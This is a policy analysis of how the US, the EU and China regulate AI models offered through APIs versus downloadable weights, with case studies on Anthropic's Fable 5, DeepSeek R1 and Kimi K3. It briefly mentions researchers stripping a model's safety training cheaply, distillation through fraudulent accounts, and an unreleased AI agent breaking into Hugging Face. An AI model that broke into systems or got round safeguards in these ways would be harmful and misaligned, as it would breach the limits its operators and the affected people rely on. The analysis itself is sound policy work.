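Anthropic negotiated with the government and did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work from Canada. It told the court that losing Fable 5 threatened its existence, because the field moves so fast that it could not catch up if it fell behind competitors.

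Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 export control statute. Legion also argued that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many US sanctions, protects Fable 5 because it forbids the government to block "informational materials" such as books and films. This second argument was less direct, because Lutnick had not cited that act as one of his grounds.

Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction while the case was pending. It dropped the case once Anthropic had restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The judge therefore did not decide whether API access is an export.

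In return for the department lifting the controls, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented a client harmed by the order, but it describes the breadth of Lutnick's reservation accurately.

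On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Nobody has shown that it agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic, but it knew the government could act without its agreement.

### Stricter with the API than with the download

The government had applied its strictest control to the channel that leaves a developer with the most power to prevent misuse. Anthropic could add a classifier for every user of Fable 5 in June because it hosted the model. If it had published the weights, it would have lost that power, yet the department would have had a weaker case for requiring a license because of the exemption for published technology.

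The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed this exemption for Fable 5 even without publishing it, because so many people used the model. This seems doubtful, because the hundreds of millions of people with access to the service did not receive the software and could not pass it on.

| | Sending closed weights abroad | Publishing weights | Giving foreigners API access |
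|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, from January 2025 (never enforced) | License required above 10^26 operations, with exemptions | No license | No license |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 to 30, 2026 | License required | Untested, since Anthropic did not publish the weights | License required |
| Position in December 2026 | No special control on weights | No license | No known license requirement, but the department has not renounced the power |

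McGuire told Schneider that he could not see how an administration that took this approach could permit an open-weight model as capable as Mythos. A government worried that a few users might get around the safeguards should worry more about a model whose safeguards anyone can remove. To restrict such models, it would have to narrow the exemption for published technology, which would raise the First Amendment questions that the courts left open in the encryption cases.

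The order may also have made downloadable models more attractive, because a foreign company that has just lost a hosted model without warning has good reason to want a copy that nobody else can switch off. On June 13, the day after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could run on their own hardware. A Japanese laboratory advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard these announcements as responses to the order. Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of its release.

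### Reclassification by letter

The department applied a legal category developed for an older delivery method to API access, similar to what Canada's Parliament did with streaming. Their reasons were also similar. Canada wanted similar services to have similar duties, however they reached their audience. A foreign intelligence agency seeking help with a cyberattack may likewise not care whether it holds a model's weights or only receives its answers.

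Canada, however, passed a statute after several years of public debate. Congress has not clearly given the Commerce Department power over remote access, and the bill that would do so was still pending when Lutnick withdrew his order. Even the Federal Communications Commission published a proposal and invited comments when it considered reclassifying some streaming services in 2014.

Canadian streaming services can also look up the revenue at which their duties begin. An AI developer could not learn from Lutnick's order which model abilities or safeguard weaknesses would lead to a license requirement. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, yet GPT-5.5 stayed on the market. The department may have had a good reason to treat the two models differently, but it did not publish one.

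Finally, streaming companies could argue their case to the Canadian regulator before it decided what they owed, and a court suspended the payments while it considered their appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had 90 minutes, and although Legion went to court, Lutnick withdrew the order before a judge ruled on it.

The government's best defense is that it had to act quickly. A government that discovers a dangerous flaw in a widely used model cannot wait years for a process like Canada's. Urgency could justify suspending access before a hearing, but it does not explain why Anthropic had no right to one afterward. A statute could let officials suspend a model for a few days, then require them to defend the decision before a judge under criteria developers had seen in advance.

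Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that power days before the order, along with protections against political favoritism. Several bills in Congress would create a formal federal review of powerful models. The European Union and China already regulate AI models under published rules.

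## The European Union and China: how laws in force treat APIs and downloads

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that supply a model in the EU, whether customers use it through an API or download its weights. China's rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in China. A developer that only publishes weights can therefore have duties under EU law but none under the Chinese rules.

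### Placing a model on the market

The AI Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot, from the general-purpose model that runs inside it. The duties for models, which took effect on August 2, 2025, fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model. Most of these duties begin when the provider places the model on the EU market, meaning that it first supplies the model there as part of a commercial activity. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model.

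The delivery channel makes no difference under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act defines a general-purpose model by what it can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". The Act's preamble, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, lists APIs, software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to place a model on the market. A developer that shipped its weights to Spain on a hard drive would have the same duties as one that offered an API there. The preamble also covers developers that build a model into their own product, so a company cannot avoid the duties by offering only a chatbot.

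*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out how the European Commission identifies general-purpose models. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate text or speech or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, however much training it had. The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but developers can estimate it easily. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

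### The exemption for open models

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the text of the four basic duties of a provider:

- Keep technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to regulators on request.
- Give companies that build the model into their products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect website owners who refuse to let developers train on their material.
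- Publish a summary of the training content.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* notes that they also need no representative, and that the exemptions reflect open models' contribution to research and transparency. People who have the weights can examine a model themselves, so they depend less on the developer's documentation. But they cannot tell from the weights which books or websites the developer used for training, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

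To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and the license must let people obtain, use, modify and distribute the model. A research-only license does not meet this test, and neither does one that makes companies with a very large number of users ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licenses have done. One model on a download site can therefore be subject to two of the four basic duties while another on the same site is subject to all four.

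The European Commission adds that the developer must not monetize the model. A company that gives its weights to universities but charges businesses for them would lose the exemption. A developer can sell optional services alongside free weights and keep the exemption, as long as people can use the model without buying those services. The optional services probably include an API for the same model, which matters to developers such as Alibaba that publish weights and also charge for hosting.

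### Why the exemption ends at 10^25 operations

"Systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes this risk above 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering.

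These duties apply to open models too, and providers of open models above the threshold also lose their exemptions from the basic duties. The exemptions make sense for duties meant mainly to inform people, because publishing a model already provides some of that information, but publication does not make a model less useful for a cyberattack.

The preamble also states that early notice to the Commission is especially important for open models, because measures to comply with the Act may be harder to carry out after release. This difficulty would be a reason to make the rules stricter for downloads than for APIs, but it appears in the Act only to explain the notification duty, which is the same for both.

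The 10^25 figure is a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model lacks the abilities that would make it a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. One criterion is the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A company that offers its model through an API can count these users from its customer records, but the developer of a downloadable model may have no registered users even if many European businesses run copies.

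Lawmakers allowed for the delivery channel to matter more than it does now. The preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, allows thresholds for systemic risk to "take into account the way the model will be placed on the market", although the current threshold does not.

### One model in four cases

Suppose a company in Seoul trains a language model with 4 × 10^24 operations and sells access to it in the EU through an API. The company has all the basic duties and needs an EU representative. Six months later it publishes the weights under a free license, along with the required information. It then no longer needs the representative or the two kinds of documentation, but it must keep its copyright policy and training summary.

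The company then trains a larger model using 4 × 10^25 operations. It notifies the Commission, takes on the duties for systemic risk and opens an API. It keeps all its duties when it publishes the model's weights.

| Duty | Smaller model, API only | Smaller model, open weights | Larger model, API only | Larger model, open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
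| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against theft and tampering | No | No | Yes | Yes, though guarding the weights is pointless after release |

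The last two columns are nearly identical. The duty to reduce risk mentions neither channel, but it is much heavier for a downloadable model because the company has to do nearly all the work before release. Suppose the company's tests show that the larger model can break into hospital networks, and that the only reliable protection is a filter on the server. The company could argue that the API version is safe enough, but it could hardly say the same of the weights. The Act has no separate rule against publishing weights, but this company might be unable to publish them lawfully.

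The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, does mention downloads. Signatories must protect the weights of a model with systemic risk from theft until they publish or securely delete the weights, unless anybody can already download a more capable model. The unenforced US rule on closed weights had a similar exception.

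### Apertus, an open model below the threshold

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre lead the development of Apertus, a family of models. Its developers publish the training data, code and methods as well as the weights. The larger version of Apertus 1.5 has 70 billion weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens and the new version on about 2 trillion more.

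By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^24 operations, which is well above the 10^23 test for a general-purpose model but below the threshold for systemic risk. About 7 trillion more tokens would have put the model over that threshold, and its developers would have had to notify the Commission and assess systemic risks, even if the extra training had barely improved the model.

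Apertus currently appears to qualify for the open-source exemptions because its developers release the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. A university might also argue that giving a model away is not a commercial activity and therefore does not count as placing it on the market.

The developers have nevertheless documented much of what the Act requires, releasing Apertus 1.0 with transparency documents that follow the Act's template. They train only on openly available data and publish a list of every dataset, so outsiders can check far more than they could from a summary. When a website owner opts out of crawling, the developers also remove the site's pages from copies that others collected earlier. This practice bears directly on the copyright duty, which still applies under the exemption.

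Anyone who downloads Apertus 1.5 must first agree to an acceptable-use policy. This step also gives the developers a way to send updates to the people who run the model, which preserves a little of the contact that a download normally ends. The Commission's approach allows reasonable safety measures on access, so Apertus probably keeps its exemptions.

Apertus shows that a public project can meet the copyright and transparency duties while publishing nearly everything. It provides less evidence about whether the systemic-risk duties are practical for open models, because those duties do not apply to it.

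### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize providers that failed to meet their duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to the European Commission (2025).

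The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, writes Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the office very cooperative before August, and reads the requests as a sign that it now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office has limited resources for checking the answers, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

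The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI Omnibus. Its main delays are to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that some of those rules will now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 53, which contains the basic duties and the open-source exemption.

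The new powers work better on hosted models. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and a company with an API can obey by blocking European customers, but the order does not reach copies people have already downloaded. Open weights are easier to inspect, though, because the AI Office can download them and run its own tests, while it has to ask the provider for access to a closed model.

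The Act requires providers to notify the Commission of the most powerful models but not to obtain a license, so they do not need to wait for approval before release. Early notice of a downloadable model therefore helps only if officials examine the model and intervene before the developer publishes it.

### Hosts and people who modify models

The EU's market rule is less effective once other companies use the weights. Suppose a French cloud company downloads the Seoul company's larger model and sells access to it through its own API. The Seoul company placed the model on the market and remains its provider. The French company normally has none of the duties of a model provider, even though only it can see what its customers ask for and cut off their access.

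It may have other duties. Since August 2026, companies that offer chatbots in the EU have had to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. This rule is meant to keep users from being misled, and does little to stop them from misusing the model.

The French company could also fine-tune the model before selling access. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would normally become the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25. The researchers who removed Llama 2's safety training for under $200 used a tiny fraction of that.

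The high bar is useful because thousands of small firms adapt open models for tasks such as answering customers' questions, and few could afford to evaluate systemic risks. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger, because removing safeguards takes far less computing than teaching a model new skills. A rule covering any modification intended to remove safeguards would address the problem more directly, though intent is harder to prove than computing use.

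The Act's compute threshold has a similar weakness for original models. As training becomes more efficient, a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations may match the capabilities of models that once needed more. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the EU covers more models and more kinds of risk than any US state law, partly because of this power and partly because American lawmakers tend to set higher thresholds.

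### China: a filing for services to the public

China does not yet have a general AI law. The law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) reports that the government's main planning agency said in July it would speed up work on one. For now, the main rules for chatbots and similar products are in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023.

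The measures apply to companies that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The draft published in April 2023 did not contain this exclusion. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size, and a bank can use one for internal paperwork, without coming under the measures.

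Publishing weights is not in itself a service to the public either. When Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it gave people a file they could use to build a service. The measures apply to Moonshot for its own public chatbot, and to any other company that uses the weights to run one in China.

Under the measures, a service must complete a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning that it can influence what people think or bring them together to act. In practice, this broad phrase covers most chatbots that are open to the public. The provider applies through its provincial cyberspace office, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), publishes a list of the services that complete the process.

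A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 describes the safety tests that support a company's application. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions on 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer, so a company cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

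In broadcasting terms, China's filing is closer to a license than a notification, because officials can ask for changes and withhold a filing number, and a service that needs a number should not open to the public without one. It also resembles a broadcasting license in its concern with content, since officials can examine a service's answers before the public sees them. German media law also ties its license to influence on public opinion, but mainly to prevent any one owner from dominating debate.

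### The lighter route for apps that use an API

Many apps do not have a model of their own. A travel company, for example, might send its customers' questions to Alibaba's Qwen through an API and show them the answers. If Alibaba has already completed a filing for the model, the travel company only has to register its app with the local cyberspace office. The app must prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

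This saves officials from reviewing the same model for every app that uses it. It also gives small companies a reason to choose a filed model. Foreign models without a filing are at a disadvantage, even when their weights are free to download.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing* (2026) says registration is for apps that directly use the abilities of a filed model "through an API or other means". The split between registration and filing therefore depends on whether officials have already reviewed the model behind the app, not on whether the app uses an API. A company that downloads an open model and fine-tunes it has changed what officials reviewed, so it would probably need its own filing.

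The official counts show how quickly both lists are growing.

| Cumulative total | Services with a filing | Registered apps and functions |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 31, 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first row comes from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the second from Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026) and the third from the CAC. Registrations more than doubled in ten months, while filings rose by two-thirds. In September and October, local offices registered 224 apps, compared with 133 new filings. One would expect this as more companies build on existing models, but the figures count only completed procedures, so we can't tell from them how many apps never went through one.

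The filings for September and October included three services that run on the user's phone. Such a service may work without a connection to any server, so it is neither an API nor a public download. The Chinese rule still covers it because it is a service to the public, so regulators don't need to decide which channel it belongs to.

China's 2023 regulation on synthetic text, images and sound also covers companies that supply the technology behind a service, according to *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). These suppliers must file their algorithms if their technology could influence public opinion. A company that sells API access only to other businesses may therefore have duties even if it never deals with the public.

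### Publishers and hosts

Neither law's basic trigger depends on whether a model is offered through an API or as a download, but the two laws put responsibility on different companies. The EU starts with whoever first supplies the model, and China starts with whoever offers a service to the public.

| Activity | EU duties for general-purpose models | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Running a public chatbot on one's own model | Yes | Yes, normally with a filing |
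| Publishing weights without running a service | Yes, with exemptions for free and open models below the systemic-risk threshold | No |
| Hosting another developer's model for the public | Normally none for the host | Yes, with a filing or registration |
| Running a downloaded copy in private | No | No |

The second and third rows are near opposites. The EU can require a developer to assess a powerful model before publishing the weights, but it has little power over a host that later runs the model carelessly. China regulates the host but not the publication of weights. This approach suits the aim of controlling what the Chinese public reads, because weights have no audience until someone turns them into a service.

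It is much less suited to preventing cyberattacks. A criminal does not need a public chatbot to break into a company's network, and may prefer a private copy that nobody monitors. The content tests for a Chinese filing would also reveal little about a model's hacking abilities, because the 31 risks in the 2024 standard mostly concern matters such as subversion, discrimination and privacy. The measures could require Z.ai to get approval for a chatbot that answers questions about history, but would not stop it from publishing GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks.

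The EU's approach is better for this kind of harm because it applies before the weights spread and requires tests for cyber risks. But once somebody has a private copy, neither EU nor Chinese law gives a regulator a company to supervise, as the last row of the table shows.

A country could combine the two triggers by giving the developer duties before it supplies a model and each host duties while it runs a service. The host's duties could be modest, such as keeping the safeguards on and closing accounts used for attacks. Regulators already separate the two roles under other laws. For example, European privacy authorities have acted against DeepSeek's app while its weights remained available to download.

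## DeepSeek R1: one model through an app, an API, other hosts and a download

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the company said it performed on par with OpenAI's o1. Within a month, people could use R1 through DeepSeek, through American cloud companies or on their own machines. Italy and South Korea acted only against DeepSeek's own service, which made sense because they were worried about what DeepSeek did with users' data. The same measures would have done very little for a government worried about what R1 could do, because people could still use the model elsewhere.

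### How R1 spread in a month

DeepSeek (2025) launched R1 on its website, through an API and as downloadable weights at the same time. It released the weights under the MIT License, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1 and allowed API customers to train their own models on R1's answers.

American cloud companies soon offered R1 themselves. Microsoft had it on its Azure cloud and its programming site GitHub by January 29, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (2025), and Amazon had it on its cloud a day later. Neither company needed a contract with DeepSeek, because the MIT License covered R1. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promised in *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock* that it would not share customers' inputs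 or the model's outputs with any model provider.

Microsoft also planned to let people run small versions of R1 on their laptops. The first was to have 1.5 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for R1, according to Neowin's *Microsoft brings DeepSeek R1 to Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so a regulator who wanted to ban "R1" would first have had to decide whether the ban covered this model.

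On February 18 the American search company Perplexity released a modified version of R1 called R1 1776. TestingCatalog reported that Perplexity had identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors and retrained R1 to answer questions about them. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the new model did as well as the original on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity also published the new model's weights.

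### Italy bars DeepSeek from handling Italians' data

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent DeepSeek questions on January 28. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that European data protection law did not apply to it. When officials checked on January 30, the app was gone but the website still worked, and people with accounts could log in.

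The Garante concluded in its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy, and immediately barred it from processing their personal data. DeepSeek's faults included storing the data in China without the safeguards EU law requires, publishing its privacy policy only in English and having no representative in the EU.

The order covers DeepSeek's app, website, software and related services, which probably includes the API. It does not mention the weights or other hosts. A company in Milan could still run R1 on its own server or use it through Microsoft, though it would have its own duties under the same privacy law. The Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek and did not tell internet providers to block the website, so the order would work only if DeepSeek cooperated. DeepSeek denied being subject to the law, although the Garante could threaten it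 with fines and criminal penalties.

### South Korea suspends new downloads

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, negotiated instead. It found shortcomings in DeepSeek's privacy policy and recommended that the company suspend its app while it fixed them. DeepSeek agreed, and the app disappeared from Korean app stores on the evening of February 15.

The suspension stopped only new downloads, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. One analysis had counted about 1.2 million people using DeepSeek on smartphones in South Korea in the fourth week of January, so a lot of data could still reach the company. The commission's head of investigations advised people to delete the app or avoid entering personal information (Associated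 Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025)).

In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the full text of their prompts, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts on April 10 (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). It had also begun to let users keep their text out of its training data. The app returned to app stores on April 28, after DeepSeek had published a privacy policy in Korean and accepted some of the commission's recommendations (Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*).

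The commission won these changes because DeepSeek was running a service and wanted to keep its Korean users. The commission showed no wish to restrict the weights. In March, while the app was still suspended, commission chairman Ko Hak-su said that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", though he wanted agencies to watch for security problems (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025)).

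Many Korean government agencies and companies also blocked DeepSeek on their networks or forbade employees to use the app for work. Members of the U.S. House proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices. Such bans protect an employer's information, but they don't stop an official from using DeepSeek on a personal phone, and a ban on the app alone doesn't cover R1 on Microsoft's cloud.

| Way to use R1 | Who receives the user's text | Italy's order | South Korea's suspension | A block on an office network |
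|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek | Closed | Closed to new users only | Closed at work |
| DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek | Closed | Open | Closed at work |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | Probably closed | Open | Closed at work, if the block covers it |
| Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud | The cloud company | Open | Open | Open, unless the office blocks it too |
| A downloaded copy | Whoever runs the copy | Open | Open | Open |

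The column for Italy shows what the order prohibits, whether or not DeepSeek obeyed it.

### Did users move to other hosts?

There appears to be no public count of how many Italians or Koreans switched to another host after these measures. AWS wrote in March 2025 that thousands of customers had deployed DeepSeek's R1 models on its cloud since January 30. This shows demand for other hosts, but AWS did not say where the customers were or whether they had used DeepSeek's own service before.

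South Korea would be a poor test of switching anyway, because people who could not download the app could still open the website. Most people who want a free chatbot on their phone are also unlikely to open an account with a cloud company. Blocking an app could therefore reduce casual use considerably, even if every other route stays open, but make little difference to a company with its own programmers.

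### Harm in the channel and harm in the abilities

The Italian and Korean regulators objected to how DeepSeek handled users' data. This harm depends on the delivery channel, because a downloaded copy of R1 need not send DeepSeek anything. A regulator can restrict DeepSeek's service but not the weights, which would stop the data transfers and still let hospitals and companies benefit from the model.

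Downloading a model does not remove every privacy risk. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, warns in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that people may not know whether open-weight models "phone home in some ways with our data". Weights cannot send data by themselves, but the software that runs them can. Personal data can also get into the weights. DeepSeek used customers' prompts for training, and models sometimes memorize parts of their training text, so a later model could reveal one user's details to anyone who downloads it.

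Censorship is a different problem, because R1 learned in training to avoid certain topics. A customer who ran the original weights on Amazon's cloud could get the same evasive answers as someone using DeepSeek's app. Blocking the app would not have changed those answers, but Perplexity could fix them because it had the weights. Someone else with the weights could use similar methods to remove the model's refusals to help with crimes.

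If R1 had been able to guide a beginner through an attack on a hospital's computers, the danger would have come from the model's abilities, which are the same wherever it runs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) links the main risks of open-weight models to their growing abilities. If Italy had used its order against this danger, the attacker would have lost access to DeepSeek's website, where the company could refuse requests and suspend accounts. The attacker could still have downloaded the weights the same afternoon and run the model where nobody could do either.

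### Kimi K3 restarts the argument

In July 2026 another Chinese model led US officials to consider much broader restrictions. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on July 16 and at first offered it only through its own platform. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days. Scientific American reported that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

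Moonshot published the weights of K3 on July 27. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). On the same day, seven providers were selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

By then the US government was considering how to respond. Axios had reported on July 20 that parts of the Trump administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open-source models and that K3 had revived the effort (Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*). Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable on an industrial scale and of using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government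 could impose sanctions or put companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claim (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing also leaves some room for doubt, because the June export order meant that Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot unveiled K3. This does not disprove the accusation, since a company with thousands of accounts can collect many answers in that time.

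A ban would do little about cyberattacks, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), because people in every other country could still get the model. The commentary adds that open models also help defenders. When an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face that July, the site used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its response, though this is only one incident.

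### What a ban could reach

American law may not allow the government to ban the download itself. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has suggested that courts might treat downloading an open model as an exempt transfer of information, according to the newsletter Interconnected.

But under the license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, a company that sells access to models and has, together with its affiliates, revenue above $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Companies can use K3 internally for free. Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds this threshold. The Commerce Department could try to prohibit these agreements as transactions with a foreign adversary, or the government could put Moonshot on a sanctions list. Neither approach would have worked as well against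 R1, because Amazon could host it without dealing with DeepSeek.

Blocking the agreements would affect many ordinary American users, because few people have the hardware to run K3, whose files take up 1.56 terabytes. It would not stop a well-funded attacker, who could rent enough chips to run a private copy and would not care about Moonshot's license. Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce license terms against misuse, and cite reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

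### Kristian Stout's objection

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the lawyer Kristian Stout (2026) argues that policymakers should "police the API" instead of asking whether a model is open. He points out that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using an American company's API deceptively and getting around chip controls, neither of which involves publishing weights. Anthropic had separately reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company that runs an API can see the sign-ups, payment methods and prompts of such accounts long before a regulator can.

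Stout worries that a ban on open models would protect American laboratories from the results of their own weak security and give them less reason to improve it. He also thinks a ban would fail in practice, because putting Moonshot on the Entity List would not stop an American from downloading K3. He would rather keep open models available for defense, since protecting billions of devices with a $200-a-month subscription is too expensive.

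Stout is right about distillation, which happens through an API, so the API's owner can do the most to prevent it. His advice is less helpful when the danger is what K3 itself can do, because people who run K3 on rented chips don't need anyone's API. Stout also wants governments to monitor physical infrastructure, which might catch some of these users because a model as large as K3 needs so much hardware. Catching people who use models small enough to run on a laptop would be much harder.

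When Stout published his essay on July 23, the weights were still on Moonshot's servers. A license requirement could have mattered during the four days before their release, but only if China had imposed it, since Moonshot did not need American permission to release them.

By mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models outright or put any Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that included bans on government purchases. Anthropic changed its service to stop customers from editing the record of a conversation, a technique that can help them extract a model's reasoning.

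## Bills in the US Congress in 2026: what would trigger review

Three bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would give the government a clearer legal power to block AI models than the one it used against Fable 5 in June 2026. All three would apply to the most advanced models, whether a developer offers them through an API or for download. The FRONTIER Act would also require a new report when a developer releases the weights of a model it previously offered only through an API.

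### What the FRONTIER Act counts as deployment

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. That is ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer".

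This threshold leaves out some capable models. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirtieth of the threshold. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can designate smaller models as systemic risks.

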